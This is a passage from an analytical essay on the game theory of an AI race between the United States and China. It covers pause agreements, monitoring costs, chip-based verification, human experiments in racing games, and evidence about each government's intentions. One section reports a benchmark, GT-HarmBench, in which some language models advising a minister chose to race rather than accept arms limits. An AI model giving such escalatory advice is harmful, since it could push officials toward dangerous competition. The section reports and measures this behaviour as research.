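In Gan's example, one country is six months ahead when the pause begins. If the other country cheats, it learns quickly from the leader's work at first and then more slowly as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up. Those 12 months are the leader's *response window*, and detecting the cheating after that is no use.

The window shrinks even if both countries observe the pause. They stop developing more capable systems but keep installing chips, and their total computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later therefore has more computing power and catches up faster. It would need 8.6 months if it started after one year of the pause, and 5.7 months if it started after two.

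As the window for catching a cheat gets shorter, the countries need more intensive monitoring to keep a 32% chance of detection. This monitoring costs each country 0.86 at the start, 1.46 at month 18 and 1.80 at month 24. The cost passes 1.5, the most either country will pay, at month 18.9. From then on, both would rather race than pay for monitoring, although the capability gap between them has not changed.

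| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes the leader two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both must do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

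For comparison, Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a test case, includes a pause of five years.

None of these dates is a forecast, since Gan states that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the price of monitoring is also illustrative. The result also depends on what counts as a successful breakout. In the example, a country that is overtaken during the pause loses its strategic position. But in the underlying model of AI progress, a follower that cheated from the first day and overtook the waiting leader would still lose the race. The leader would restart on schedule after 36 months and reach the final milestone first, so the follower would have no reason to cheat if only finishing first mattered.

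Each review date is also a separate game, in which mutual restraint is always worth 2.5. If both governments could foresee the agreement failing in month 19, restraint in month 15 would be worth less than 2.5, and the agreement might fail sooner. Gan thinks repeated renewal could also help, since a longer future gives each country more to lose.

Monitoring makes mutual restraint an equilibrium, but mutual racing remains one too. A country that expects its rival to cheat gets 1.0 by racing. If it pauses, it gets 1.0 when it catches the rival in time and 0.6 when it doesn't, so it races. Two governments could therefore sign an agreement with excellent monitoring and both break it immediately.

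Greater danger can make the threat to retaliate less believable. If the chance of catastrophe when both countries race were above about 53% instead of 40%, P would fall below S, turning the prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken. A country that caught its rival cheating would then rather stay paused than join the race, and the rival would know it. Gan finds this problem using the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. The threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can then last only until month 10.4.

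Fudenberg and Koh find a different relation between danger and delay, because in their model a leading firm can lower the risk by slowing down. Each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag. With the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1 from the earlier example, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace at any lag if the hazard is below 0.5, but can do so at any lag if it is above 1. Between the cutoffs, they can sustain a safe pace only up to a maximum lag, which for a constant hazard is about three times as long at 0.9 as at 0.7. Joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when disaster is likely enough, each firm would stop if and only if its rival did, and that imperfect monitoring then produces a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out in the hope that the other will stop first.

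### The odds after a breach

Aarne and Petrie's model represents the quality of detection by w, the chance that the first state to break an agreement wins the race that follows. If the other state notices at once, w is close to one half. The longer the breach stays hidden, the higher w is. If victory is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement and a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the agreement is stable as long as w is below the 0.74 reported earlier.

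Aarne and Petrie base the 10% on the survey that Roussel and colleagues also use, in which the median researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. They raise the figure to 10% because the researchers' answers allowed for the possibility that countries would cooperate. At 5%, the limit on w would be 0.70.

As in Gan's game, the limit applies to a state that is certain its rival will comply. If two states that break the agreement at the same moment have equal chances, the payoffs fit the RAND pattern, with a racing gain of 1.35 × (w − 0.5) and a shared cost of 0.325. The confidence needed is the first divided by the second:

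| Chance that the first to break the agreement wins | Confidence needed to keep it |
|---|---|
| 55% | 21% |
| 60% | 42% |
| 65% | 62% |
| 70% | 83% |
| 74% | Almost 100% |

Aarne and Petrie think it plausible that their chips would reveal a breach quickly enough to keep w below 0.74. If the two states distrust each other, w would have to be well below 0.74.

The chips could support two kinds of agreement. Under the first, they only report how a state uses them. The rival state can then respond quickly to cheating, which keeps w near one half, but both states have large amounts of unrestricted computing power, so a breach could set off a sudden and very dangerous race. Under the second, the chips block forbidden work. This makes cheating harder, but a state that found a way around the restriction would gain more, because its rival's chips would still be restricted.

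A state that is already ahead may not want to join an agreement. If it has an 80% chance of winning without one, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, compared with 1 for the agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the state behind could offer concessions, which in this case would have to raise the agreement's value to the leader by 8%. They also think that an agreement could recover from a small violation if the offender accepted more intrusive inspections for a time, though discovering one secret data centre would make it easier to suspect that there were others.

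### What inspectors learn

These models assume that states can pay for better detection. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that its main drawback is that it exposes secrets. They model a state that may arm and another that monitors it. The monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to use what it learned to attack or arm. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the states cannot make a deal.

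Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspectors learned only whether a state was complying. The states could make monitoring as close as necessary, because it costs very little compared with an arms race. This conflicts with Gan's example, in which the price of monitoring ends the agreement. Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the secrets lost through it. If Coe and Vaynman are right about budgets, Gan's agreement need not end in month 19, but the fear of losing secrets might prevent it from starting.

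Under Gan's payoffs, if inspectors brought home technical knowledge that raised the value of a breakout, T, from 3.2 to 4.2, deterrence would need 53% detection instead of 32%. With 60% detection, p* would double to 42%, and racing would become dominant again if T rose above 4.75.

Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes to make weapons of mass destruction, yet kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them. But he lived in them, and the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. Access that could have proved his innocence would also have shown his enemies how he was guarded. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he had something to hide.

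Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They failed to limit air forces, because factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft and only intrusive inspections would have revealed the switch. Britain refused such inspections, partly because they would have shown France how weak British forces were.

A large data centre is slow to build and hard to hide, but it can be difficult to tell from outside what it is being used for. An inspector may need to know what code and data the chips are processing to distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted one, and these are among the things a rival would most like to steal.

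States have sometimes found a way round the problem. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower access. At one Soviet missile factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the plant was banned without revealing details of the others. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third party that would report only whether a state was complying, though both sides would have to trust it. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political change at home, such as a new leader or social unrest, can lead states that had expected deception to risk an agreement with intensive verification.

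Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, look for monitoring of this narrower kind. They describe six largely independent ways to check how states use thousands of AI chips:

- security features built into the chips;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure such things as power use;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
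- ordinary intelligence work.

The devices would analyse what they recorded without giving inspectors the models, data or code. If all six methods were independent, they would together reach Gan's 32% even if each had only about a 6% chance of catching a violation in time. They are unlikely to be that independent. A secret data centre, for example, would escape every device installed at the declared ones.

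Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually become confident in such a system, but that much of the technology does not yet exist or has not been tested against serious attempts to defeat it. Until research advances, a determined state could probably get around the chips and sensors. The three methods that rely on people could start much sooner, but their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were.

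## How people and AI models play racing games

Researchers can't observe a government's payoffs, so they can't check whether it chose as the models predict. In an experiment, they set the payoffs themselves and watch what the players do. Most of the players are students or online volunteers who can win a few pounds or dollars.

### An AI race played for £2

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, appeared in July 2026. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research, and 340 of them finished. The average age was about 28, and 44% were South African. In the game, each player ran a company that competed with one other player's for "technological supremacy".

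In each round, both players chose Safe (cooperating) or Unsafe (racing) at the same time. Safe moved a player's company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The company that went further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

A winner could still lose all its earnings from the race in a "setback". The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Tied players faced the same risk, but losers faced none.

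The payoffs in each round were (R, T, P, S) = (1, 2.4, 2, 0.6). That is a deadlock, because racing is dominant and two racers each get more than two cautious players. The danger counts only at the end. Suppose that each player makes the same choice in all nine rounds, and let m be the maximum risk. The payoffs for the whole race are then:

- R = 50 + 9 × 1 = 59
- T = (1 − m)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − m)
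- P = (1 − m)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − m)
- S = 9 × 0.6 = 5.4

The race as a whole stays a deadlock until m reaches about 13%, where P falls to 59. It is then a prisoner's dilemma until about 51%, where T falls to 59 as well, and a stag hunt from there to 92%. Fernández Domingos and Han do not give belief thresholds, but these payoffs imply them:

| Maximum risk | R | T | P | S | Game | Confidence needed to stay safe | Unsafe choices after round 1 |
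|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | Racing is dominant | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 3% | 56% |

None of the three groups played a prisoner's dilemma. The confidence a player needed fell from 68% in the 60% group to 3% in the 90% group, yet the two groups chose Unsafe equally often. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance. The 10% group raced more, but the researchers added it later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in racing was not statistically significant in an analysis that adjusted for nationality and other traits.

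Players could also mix safe and unsafe choices, which may help to explain why the higher risk did not deter them. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival that is always safe wins by half a step and faces only a 10% chance of a setback. That is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for a tie between two safe players. A small cut in safety therefore raised a player's expected score even where constant racing was ruinous, as in the ratchet that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

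The rival's last choice predicted a player's next choice better than the risk did. Among players who had last chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Trailing also mattered, at least when both players had last chosen Safe. In that case, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. Models in which players who fall behind gamble predict a pattern like this.

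The evidence for the trailing effect is weaker than the title suggests. The researchers found it in an exploratory analysis, where it was only just statistically significant, and it lost significance when they left out what players had done in the first round. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, leaders were, by the estimates, slightly more likely than trailing players to choose it again. The evidence for an effect of the rival's last move is also weaker than it looks. In the analysis planned in advance, which let each pair have its own general level of racing, that effect was much smaller and narrowly missed significance. Some pairs may have raced more than others throughout, which can look like imitation.

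The danger in this experiment was also private. In an AI race, a catastrophe would harm the loser too, but here losing protected a player. At a maximum risk of 90%, a player facing an opponent that always raced could keep 16.6 points by choosing Safe once and staying half a step behind, whereas a tie was worth 6.8. So the experiment does not test the shared cost, c, on which the argument for restraint between states depends.

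### Do players follow risk dominance?

In simpler stag hunts, players respond much more clearly to the threshold p*. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 players and ran a new one at Brown University. Their students played 16 stag hunts at once, for 15 rounds, with a new partner in each round. R was always 90 and P was always 60, while T and S varied. These are seven of the 16 games, with the share of the 70 players in the main version who cooperated:

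| T | S | p* | Round 1 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 24% | 84% | 97% |
| 45 | 30 | 40% | 74% | 80% |
| 45 | 20 | 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 65 | 30 | 55% | 56% | 36% |
| 65 | 10 | 67% | 44% | 10% |
| 85 | 40 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 85 | 10 | 91% | 40% | 9% |

Cooperation is risk-dominant in the first three games, where p* is below one half. Players generally cooperate less as p* rises, and the differences between games grow as players gain experience. In the game with a threshold of two thirds, the same as in the RAND example with c at 3, only one player in ten was still cooperating at the end.

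But one half is not a reliable dividing line. By round 15, fewer players cooperated in a game with a threshold of 47% than in one with a threshold of 80%. One possible reason is that a player who cooperated alone lost 40 points in the 47% game but only 20 in the 80% game. The threshold in the 80% game was high because a player who raced against a cooperator gave up so few points, and players may have focused more on what they could lose by trusting the other player.

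Cooperation varied even more across the pooled experiments. In games with thresholds between 50% and 90%, the share of players who cooperated in the eighth round ranged from 0% to 90%. Part of the difference came from how many games people played at once. Dal Bó and colleagues gave other students a single stag hunt per round, with a p* of 62%, and cooperation rose to a high level with experience. It had fallen to 20% among the students who played the same game alongside 15 other games. One explanation they consider is that complexity makes people more sensitive to doubts about each other. If so, two governments with many disputes at once might find restraint harder than a single stag hunt would suggest.

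### Retaliation and practice

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 players and 157,170 choices, to see how well the threat of retaliation works. In most of these experiments, each round had a fixed chance, δ, of being followed by another. In others, the players met only once, so δ was zero.

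Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium if δ reaches the grim-trigger limit, which is 0.5 for payoffs of (3, 5, 1, 0). For grim trigger to be risk-dominant over constant racing, the chance must be higher:

δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S)

This gives 0.6 for the same payoffs. The limit is higher because a player who is unsure of the other also has to consider S, which the equilibrium condition ignores. The table shows how many players cooperated in the first round of a repeated game:

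| Condition | First game | Seventh game |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium | 34% | 14% |
| Cooperation can be an equilibrium | 51% | 49% |
| Cooperation is not risk-dominant | 36% | 16% |
| Cooperation is risk-dominant | 54% | 56% |

About half the players therefore race from the start even when the threat of retaliation is credible. Whether cooperation is risk-dominant predicts their choices only slightly better. In two sets of experiments with δ at 0.875, cooperation was risk-dominant, yet only about a third of players began the seventh game by cooperating. In a third set with the same δ but less temptation to defect, 86% did.

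The first column is probably the better guide to an AI race, because states will not get six practice races. Dal Bó and Fréchette also estimate, for one typical set of payoffs, how cooperation changes when δ rises from about 0.1 to 0.9. It rises from 49% to 62% in the first game, but from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth, so inexperienced players respond much less than practised ones. Governments have advisers and a long record of other arms races to study, so they may start with more understanding than a student does. These results are still a reason to doubt that better detection would change their behaviour as sharply as the formulas imply.

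People can also cooperate for longer than the theory predicts when they know which round is the last. In a meta-analysis of such games, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) found that payoffs significantly affected how many players cooperated at the start. Payoffs would not have this effect if everyone reasoned backward from the end.

Individuals also differ. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025), in *Coordination and Cooperation*, report that people who cooperate in a stag hunt are significantly more likely to cooperate in repeated games, and suggest that some people are less troubled by uncertainty about what others will do. So two leaders with the same payoffs and intelligence could choose differently.

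### Do choices match stated beliefs?

Belief thresholds matter only if players act on their beliefs. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021) asked players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma how likely the other player was to cooperate in each round. One group played exactly eight rounds, while the other group's game had a seven-in-eight chance of continuing after each round.

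On average, the players' estimates were close to what others did. Players who cooperated in the first round while the other defected lowered their estimate of the chance that the other would cooperate by more than 40 percentage points. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, players put the chance that the other would cooperate in the eighth below 60% if they knew it was the last round, and above 95% if the game might continue. Most players also chose strategies that were the best, or nearly the best, given their beliefs. Gill and Rosokha (2024), in *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, likewise found that beliefs strongly predict cooperation.

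However, players were systematically too pessimistic at the start of the open-ended game and too optimistic near the end of the fixed one. Even after a lot of practice, they still held different beliefs from one another, because they rarely saw the sequences of moves that would have distinguished one strategy from another. For example, a player who always races never learns whether the other would have kept cooperating. Two states that race from the start could stay wrong about each other in the same way.

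The evidence is less consistent for games played once. Aoyagi and colleagues cite an experiment by Nyarko and Schotter in which people mostly chose the best response to their stated beliefs, and one by Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker in which they did so less often. Rey-Biel found a high rate of best responses and suggested that the rate depends on how simple the game is. An AI race is not simple, and its decisive phase may happen only once.

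These players also knew their payoffs and had seen the outcomes of many earlier games. In the main experiment, researchers asked them what the other player would do, but not what the other player believed about them. The experiment therefore didn't measure the second-order beliefs that can start a race between two well-meaning states. Researchers can survey politicians about their beliefs, but they can't set politicians' payoffs to test whether they act on those beliefs.

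### Language models as players

A government might ask an AI model for advice on whether to race. *GT-HarmBench* contains 1,535 scenarios based on a public catalogue of AI risks. In one of them, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same decision. The scenario is a prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs described in a story without numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate.

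The researchers tested 15 models, each playing against itself, and counted how often they made the choice that was best for the two sides together. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, that choice is to cooperate.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% |

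Of these four models, only Gemini 3 Flash mostly raced where racing is the dominant strategy and mostly cooperated where cooperation can be an equilibrium. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt, the opposite of what the payoffs would suggest. For a minister, which model was used would therefore have mattered more than which game was being played.

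The models' choices also depended on how the game was presented. When the researchers added the numerical payoffs to the stories, the models made the jointly best choice about 11 percentage points less often on average. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, the models raced about 91% of the time. An official who presented the problem as a payoff matrix could therefore get more aggressive advice than one who described the same situation in words.

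Six of the models also played under changed rules. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised the share of jointly best choices by 31 percentage points across all the games. In chicken, mutual crashes rose from 6% to 26% when the players could exchange messages and to 38% when they could sign contracts. This happened because a model that learned its rival would swerve often drove straight on, as theory predicts.

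None of this shows how ministers would choose. The models had nothing at stake, and GPT-5.1, one of the 15, wrote and checked the scenarios. Results also date quickly. Providers had withdrawn two of the models, including Grok 4.1 Fast, before the researchers could repeat their tests.

### Teams playing governments

Governments decide in groups, which most of these experiments leave out, but role-playing games come closer. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising* from 2020 to 2024. Teams, usually of two or three people, play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. Each turn, they choose policies and divide up their research effort, some of it in secret. The game continues until one or more teams can deploy an AI that would transform society.

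Players agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games. In those games, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. No team delayed its final system because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

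The rules may explain the players' behavior better than ignorance of the danger does. Teams had victory conditions, dice decided whether a finished system was safe, and the game ended after the final turn, so players never had to deal with a rival after betraying them. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation because at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

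The record is also limited. The three facilitators helped design the game and judged the results of players' moves. They then drew the lessons from memory and notes, with standard report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They give few counts, so it is hard to tell how many "quite a few" means.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that teams playing China usually reduced catastrophic risk more consistently than teams playing the United States, where elections disrupted agreements. But 35 of the games took place in Europe, the United States or Singapore, and the other eight were online, so this difference may reflect how people outside China imagine its government more than how that government would behave.

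## Estimating what Washington and Beijing believe

Whether the United States or China would hold back on AI depends on that government's payoffs and beliefs together, and an analyst can see neither.

### The same conduct from different motives

In the RAND model, a country races when p × c is less than g. Here are three governments, all with a racing gain of 2:

| Shared cost it sees (c) | Its confidence in the rival (p) | p × c | Choice | Choice if p rose to 90% |
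|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.95 | Race | Race |
| 3 | 60% | 1.8 | Race | Hold back |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 | Race | Hold back |

The first government trusts its rival almost completely but races anyway, because racing is its dominant strategy. The third greatly fears the technology and distrusts its rival even more. Both race, so they look the same from outside, but inspections would change only the third government's choice.

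Watching for longer is of limited help. Suppose an analyst in Washington thinks Beijing is equally likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, and that in a stag hunt there is a 50% chance it would distrust the United States enough to race. Seeing Beijing race raises the probability of a prisoner's dilemma from 50% to 67%. If the analyst puts the chance of such distrust at 90%, the probability rises only to 53%. A second year of racing adds no information unless Beijing's level of trust has changed in between.

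The last column of the table suggests a better test. A government that keeps racing after it has gained good reason to trust its rival probably prefers to race. The test only works once the government has such a reason, and few rivals have offered one. Last century's arms control agreements are a small sample, and they concerned ships and missiles that inspectors could count.

### Which p?

An estimate of p also needs a definition of cooperation, and the proposals for AI differ widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt dangerous advances by restricting the scale of AI training and some kinds of research. It relies on verification because the parties don't trust each other. In RAND's model, cooperation only means keeping to the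 baseline pace. The two governments have so far agreed to talk.

An expert could reasonably think that China is 95% likely to attend talks, 40% likely to accept a slower pace and 5% likely to halt. "China will probably cooperate" would then be true only if cooperating means attending talks. Each kind of cooperation also has its own payoffs, so an estimate of p for one cannot be compared with a threshold calculated for another.

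Beijing's choice may also depend on what Washington does. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the story of a race takes hold. In the stag hunt with payoffs (6, 5, 3, 1), the threshold is two thirds. Suppose Beijing would hold back with probability 60% if it saw the United States hold back and 20% if it saw the United States race. Washington should then hold back, because holding back is worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.0 and racing is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4. But an adviser who reported either 60% or 20% as fixed would have told Washington to race, since both are below the threshold. Beijing can respond in this way only if it sees the American choice before making its own, but a single estimate of "how likely China is to cooperate" leaves out whether its choice depends on Washington's.

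Neither government holds a single view of AI. In early 2025 the US government's cost-cutting office, the Department of Government Efficiency, targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal. According to Rendall and colleagues, this removed most of the federal staff who worked on AI, including on its safety. A Chinese analyst could take that as proof that Washington thinks the danger is small, but it could just as well have been a side effect of a personnel rule that nobody had checked against AI policy.

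What people say may also not reflect what they believe. Governments have reason to sound peaceful abroad whatever they intend, while at home anyone seeking money or lighter rules often has reason to make a rival sound threatening. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has opposed rules on the use of copyrighted material by saying that they would damage American prospects in the race with China. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats, though they allow that some of the people involved believe what they say. Interested parties can also be right, so their motive is only a reason to look for other evidence.

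### Asking legislators to rank the outcomes

During the Cold War, the psychologist Scott Plous tried a more direct method and asked politicians how they ranked the outcomes. *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1985) combined a survey of the US Senate with one of "surrogate Soviet political elites", people who stood in for Soviet leaders, and supplemented both with a review of American and Soviet political declarations.

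The standard model of the nuclear arms race was a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides had the same payoffs. Plous concluded that the two sides saw different payoffs, and that neither side's picture matched the true value of the outcomes. He called this a *perceptual dilemma*. Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, gives it three conditions. Each side:

- prefers mutual arms reductions to every other outcome;
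- wants above all to avoid disarming while the other side arms;
- thinks that the other side would most like to arm alone.

The first two conditions put R at the top and S at the bottom, which makes each side's own game a stag hunt. The third concerns what it believes about its rival. In numbers chosen only to show the pattern:

| | R | T | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each side wants | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
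| What each thinks the other wants | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The second row is a prisoner's dilemma, so each side expects the other to race whatever happens, and so p is zero. Each side then races to get 1 instead of 0, although each could have had 5 if both had cooperated.

The survey improves on watching what governments do because it separates payoffs from p, which conduct mixes together. Questions about a respondent's own side bear on payoffs, and questions about the other side bear on p. The survey still leaves out second-order beliefs. Even if Washington discovered that Moscow preferred mutual reductions, it would have to keep arming for as long as Moscow believed that the Americans wanted to arm alone.

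The third condition also fits more than one game. A rival that would most like to arm alone could be in a prisoner's dilemma or in a game of chicken, where it would rather give way than have both sides arm. Two senators could agree that the Soviet Union wanted superiority above all, yet one could conclude that it would never stop arming and the other that it would back down if the United States kept arming.

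The most damaging objection is that legislators may have made their own country's preferences sound better than they were. A legislator who is asked whether the country would prefer mutual disarmament or an unchallenged arsenal knows that disarmament sounds better, but has no such reason to describe the enemy favorably. If both governments were in a prisoner's dilemma, and their representatives flattered their own side while describing the other accurately, their answers would show exactly the pattern that Plous called a perceptual dilemma.

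People from other countries have less reason to flatter either superpower. For the 1993 article, Plous asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what Soviet and American leaders preferred, and counted their answers as further evidence for the perceptual dilemma. But in a 1990 Australian follow-up, which covered federal parliamentarians, the Chamber of Commerce, the army and peace groups, respondents more often saw a prisoner's dilemma than a perceptual one. Many thought both superpowers were aggressive and a nuclear war was not unlikely, though the groups differed.

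The outsiders' answers show only how the superpowers looked from Canberra or Jerusalem. The stand-ins' answers may not match the Politburo's views, since nobody could compare the two. The senators were actual policymakers, but they voted on weapons budgets and did not run the arms race. Even an honest ranking gives only the order of preferences, which is not enough to calculate a belief threshold.

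By 1993 Plous accepted that Soviet and American preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, and argued only that a perceptual dilemma later fit better. If so, the game changed while the arms race continued, and a correct estimate of the two sides' preferences from one decade would have been wrong in another.

### Testing a rival with restraint

In an experiment also titled *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1987) tested two strategies for getting players to cooperate. Some people played a prisoner's dilemma and others a perceptual dilemma, each against one of the two strategies. The first copied whatever the player did, and the second did the same after an opening period of unconditional cooperation. Players who faced the first strategy stayed competitive in both games. The second strategy produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual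 dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma.

A period of one-sided restraint can correct a false belief, and the rival's response gives some indication of which game it is playing. The 1993 article recommends a clear series of disarmament initiatives with a time limit.

The limit keeps the potential loss small. Suppose two states are racing each other with payoffs of (6, 5, 3, 1), and that these payoffs build up evenly over the period. A state that holds back alone for the first tenth of the period loses 0.2 if its rival ignores the gesture and the state then resumes racing. If the rival joins in for the remaining nine tenths, the state gains 2.5. The gesture is worthwhile if the chance of a response is above about 7%, far below the two thirds needed to justify holding back for the whole period.

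The calculation is less reassuring for AI because it assumes that the decisive system does not arrive during the pause and that the rival can see the pause. A hostile rival might also join the pause temporarily to gain time. The 7% would be too low if losing a few months could decide the outcome.

A survey like Plous's could still be useful. Officials in both capitals would rank the four outcomes by their own side's preferences, then by what they think the other side prefers, and then by what they think the other side believes they prefer. The third ranking would measure the second-order beliefs that Plous's conditions leave out. However, officials who suspected that the other capital would see their answers would have a strong reason to sound peaceful.

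### What Washington's words and actions suggest

American leaders in government and industry say openly that they want the United States to lead in AI. The 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that the United States is ahead of China and everyone else and will stay ahead, and Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg on the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

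Taken at face value, these statements describe a large gap in payoff between first and second place, which raises g. They contain almost nothing about c, and they don't show whether the speaker would still want to race if China were certain to stop. They may affect second-order beliefs more. Chinese officials read them too, and if those officials take them literally, they will put the chance of American restraint close to zero. An American official who understands this should then expect less restraint from Beijing, whatever Beijing wants.

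American policy has been less single-minded than the slogans suggest. Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the US government has not consistently adopted a racing posture. That seems right, but it doesn't show that Washington is inclined to hold back. We could learn much about g from the sales only if the government allowed them because it expects China's AI to be useful to everyone. It could instead want the revenue, or officials who favour trade could have prevailed temporarily.

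Anthropic has pushed hard in the opposite direction. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before a Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. Since September 2025, the company has also refused to provide its models to firms majority-owned by entities based in China or other restricted regions, wherever those firms are located. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and currently have a substantial lead in computing power. These are one company's views on the value of leading in AI and how to keep the lead, so they are evidence about the US government's payoffs only to the extent that officials accept them.

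Spending is even harder to interpret, because the same data centre can be used to race to superintelligence or to sell chatbots and office software.

### Is China racing?

The case for racing depends on the premise that the rival is racing or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote a version of this premise from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which says China sees AI as "a mechanism for authoritarian population control, full stop". In Plous's terms, an American investor has supplied China's entries in the second row of the table.

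Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they find that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to get there first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the story of such a race almost entirely to people and groups associated with the United States. Their references also include some contrary evidence, such as an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

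The qualifier "at least in public" matters because a state that hoped to win by surprise would also keep quiet. But a secret programme of the necessary size would need chips, power and researchers, and the longer none is discovered, the less likely it is that one exists. The American origin of the narrative is weaker evidence, because many true claims about closed governments have come from their rivals.

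Even if Rendall and colleagues are right that China is not racing now, the reason matters. China might not believe that superintelligence would be decisive, in which case its g is small. It might see the danger clearly, in which case its c is large. Or it might want to race but lack the chips, in which case its restraint would not reveal its preferences and would end once it had enough chips. American export controls make this third possibility hard to exclude. The better the controls work, the less Washington can learn about Chinese intentions from the pace of Chinese AI.

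Whether China is cooperating also depends on how cooperation is defined. China is developing advanced AI quickly but, on this account, without a special push for superintelligence. That counts as cooperating if the standard is the baseline pace, and as racing if the standard is a halt. Some of the argument over whether China is racing is about which standard to use, although the participants usually present it as an argument about China.

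If Americans widely believe that China is racing to superintelligence and it isn't, their mistake is half of a perceptual dilemma. If the United States races in response, it could create the other half by leading China to believe, also wrongly, that the United States would rather race than cooperate.

### A proposed slowdown and Beijing's reply

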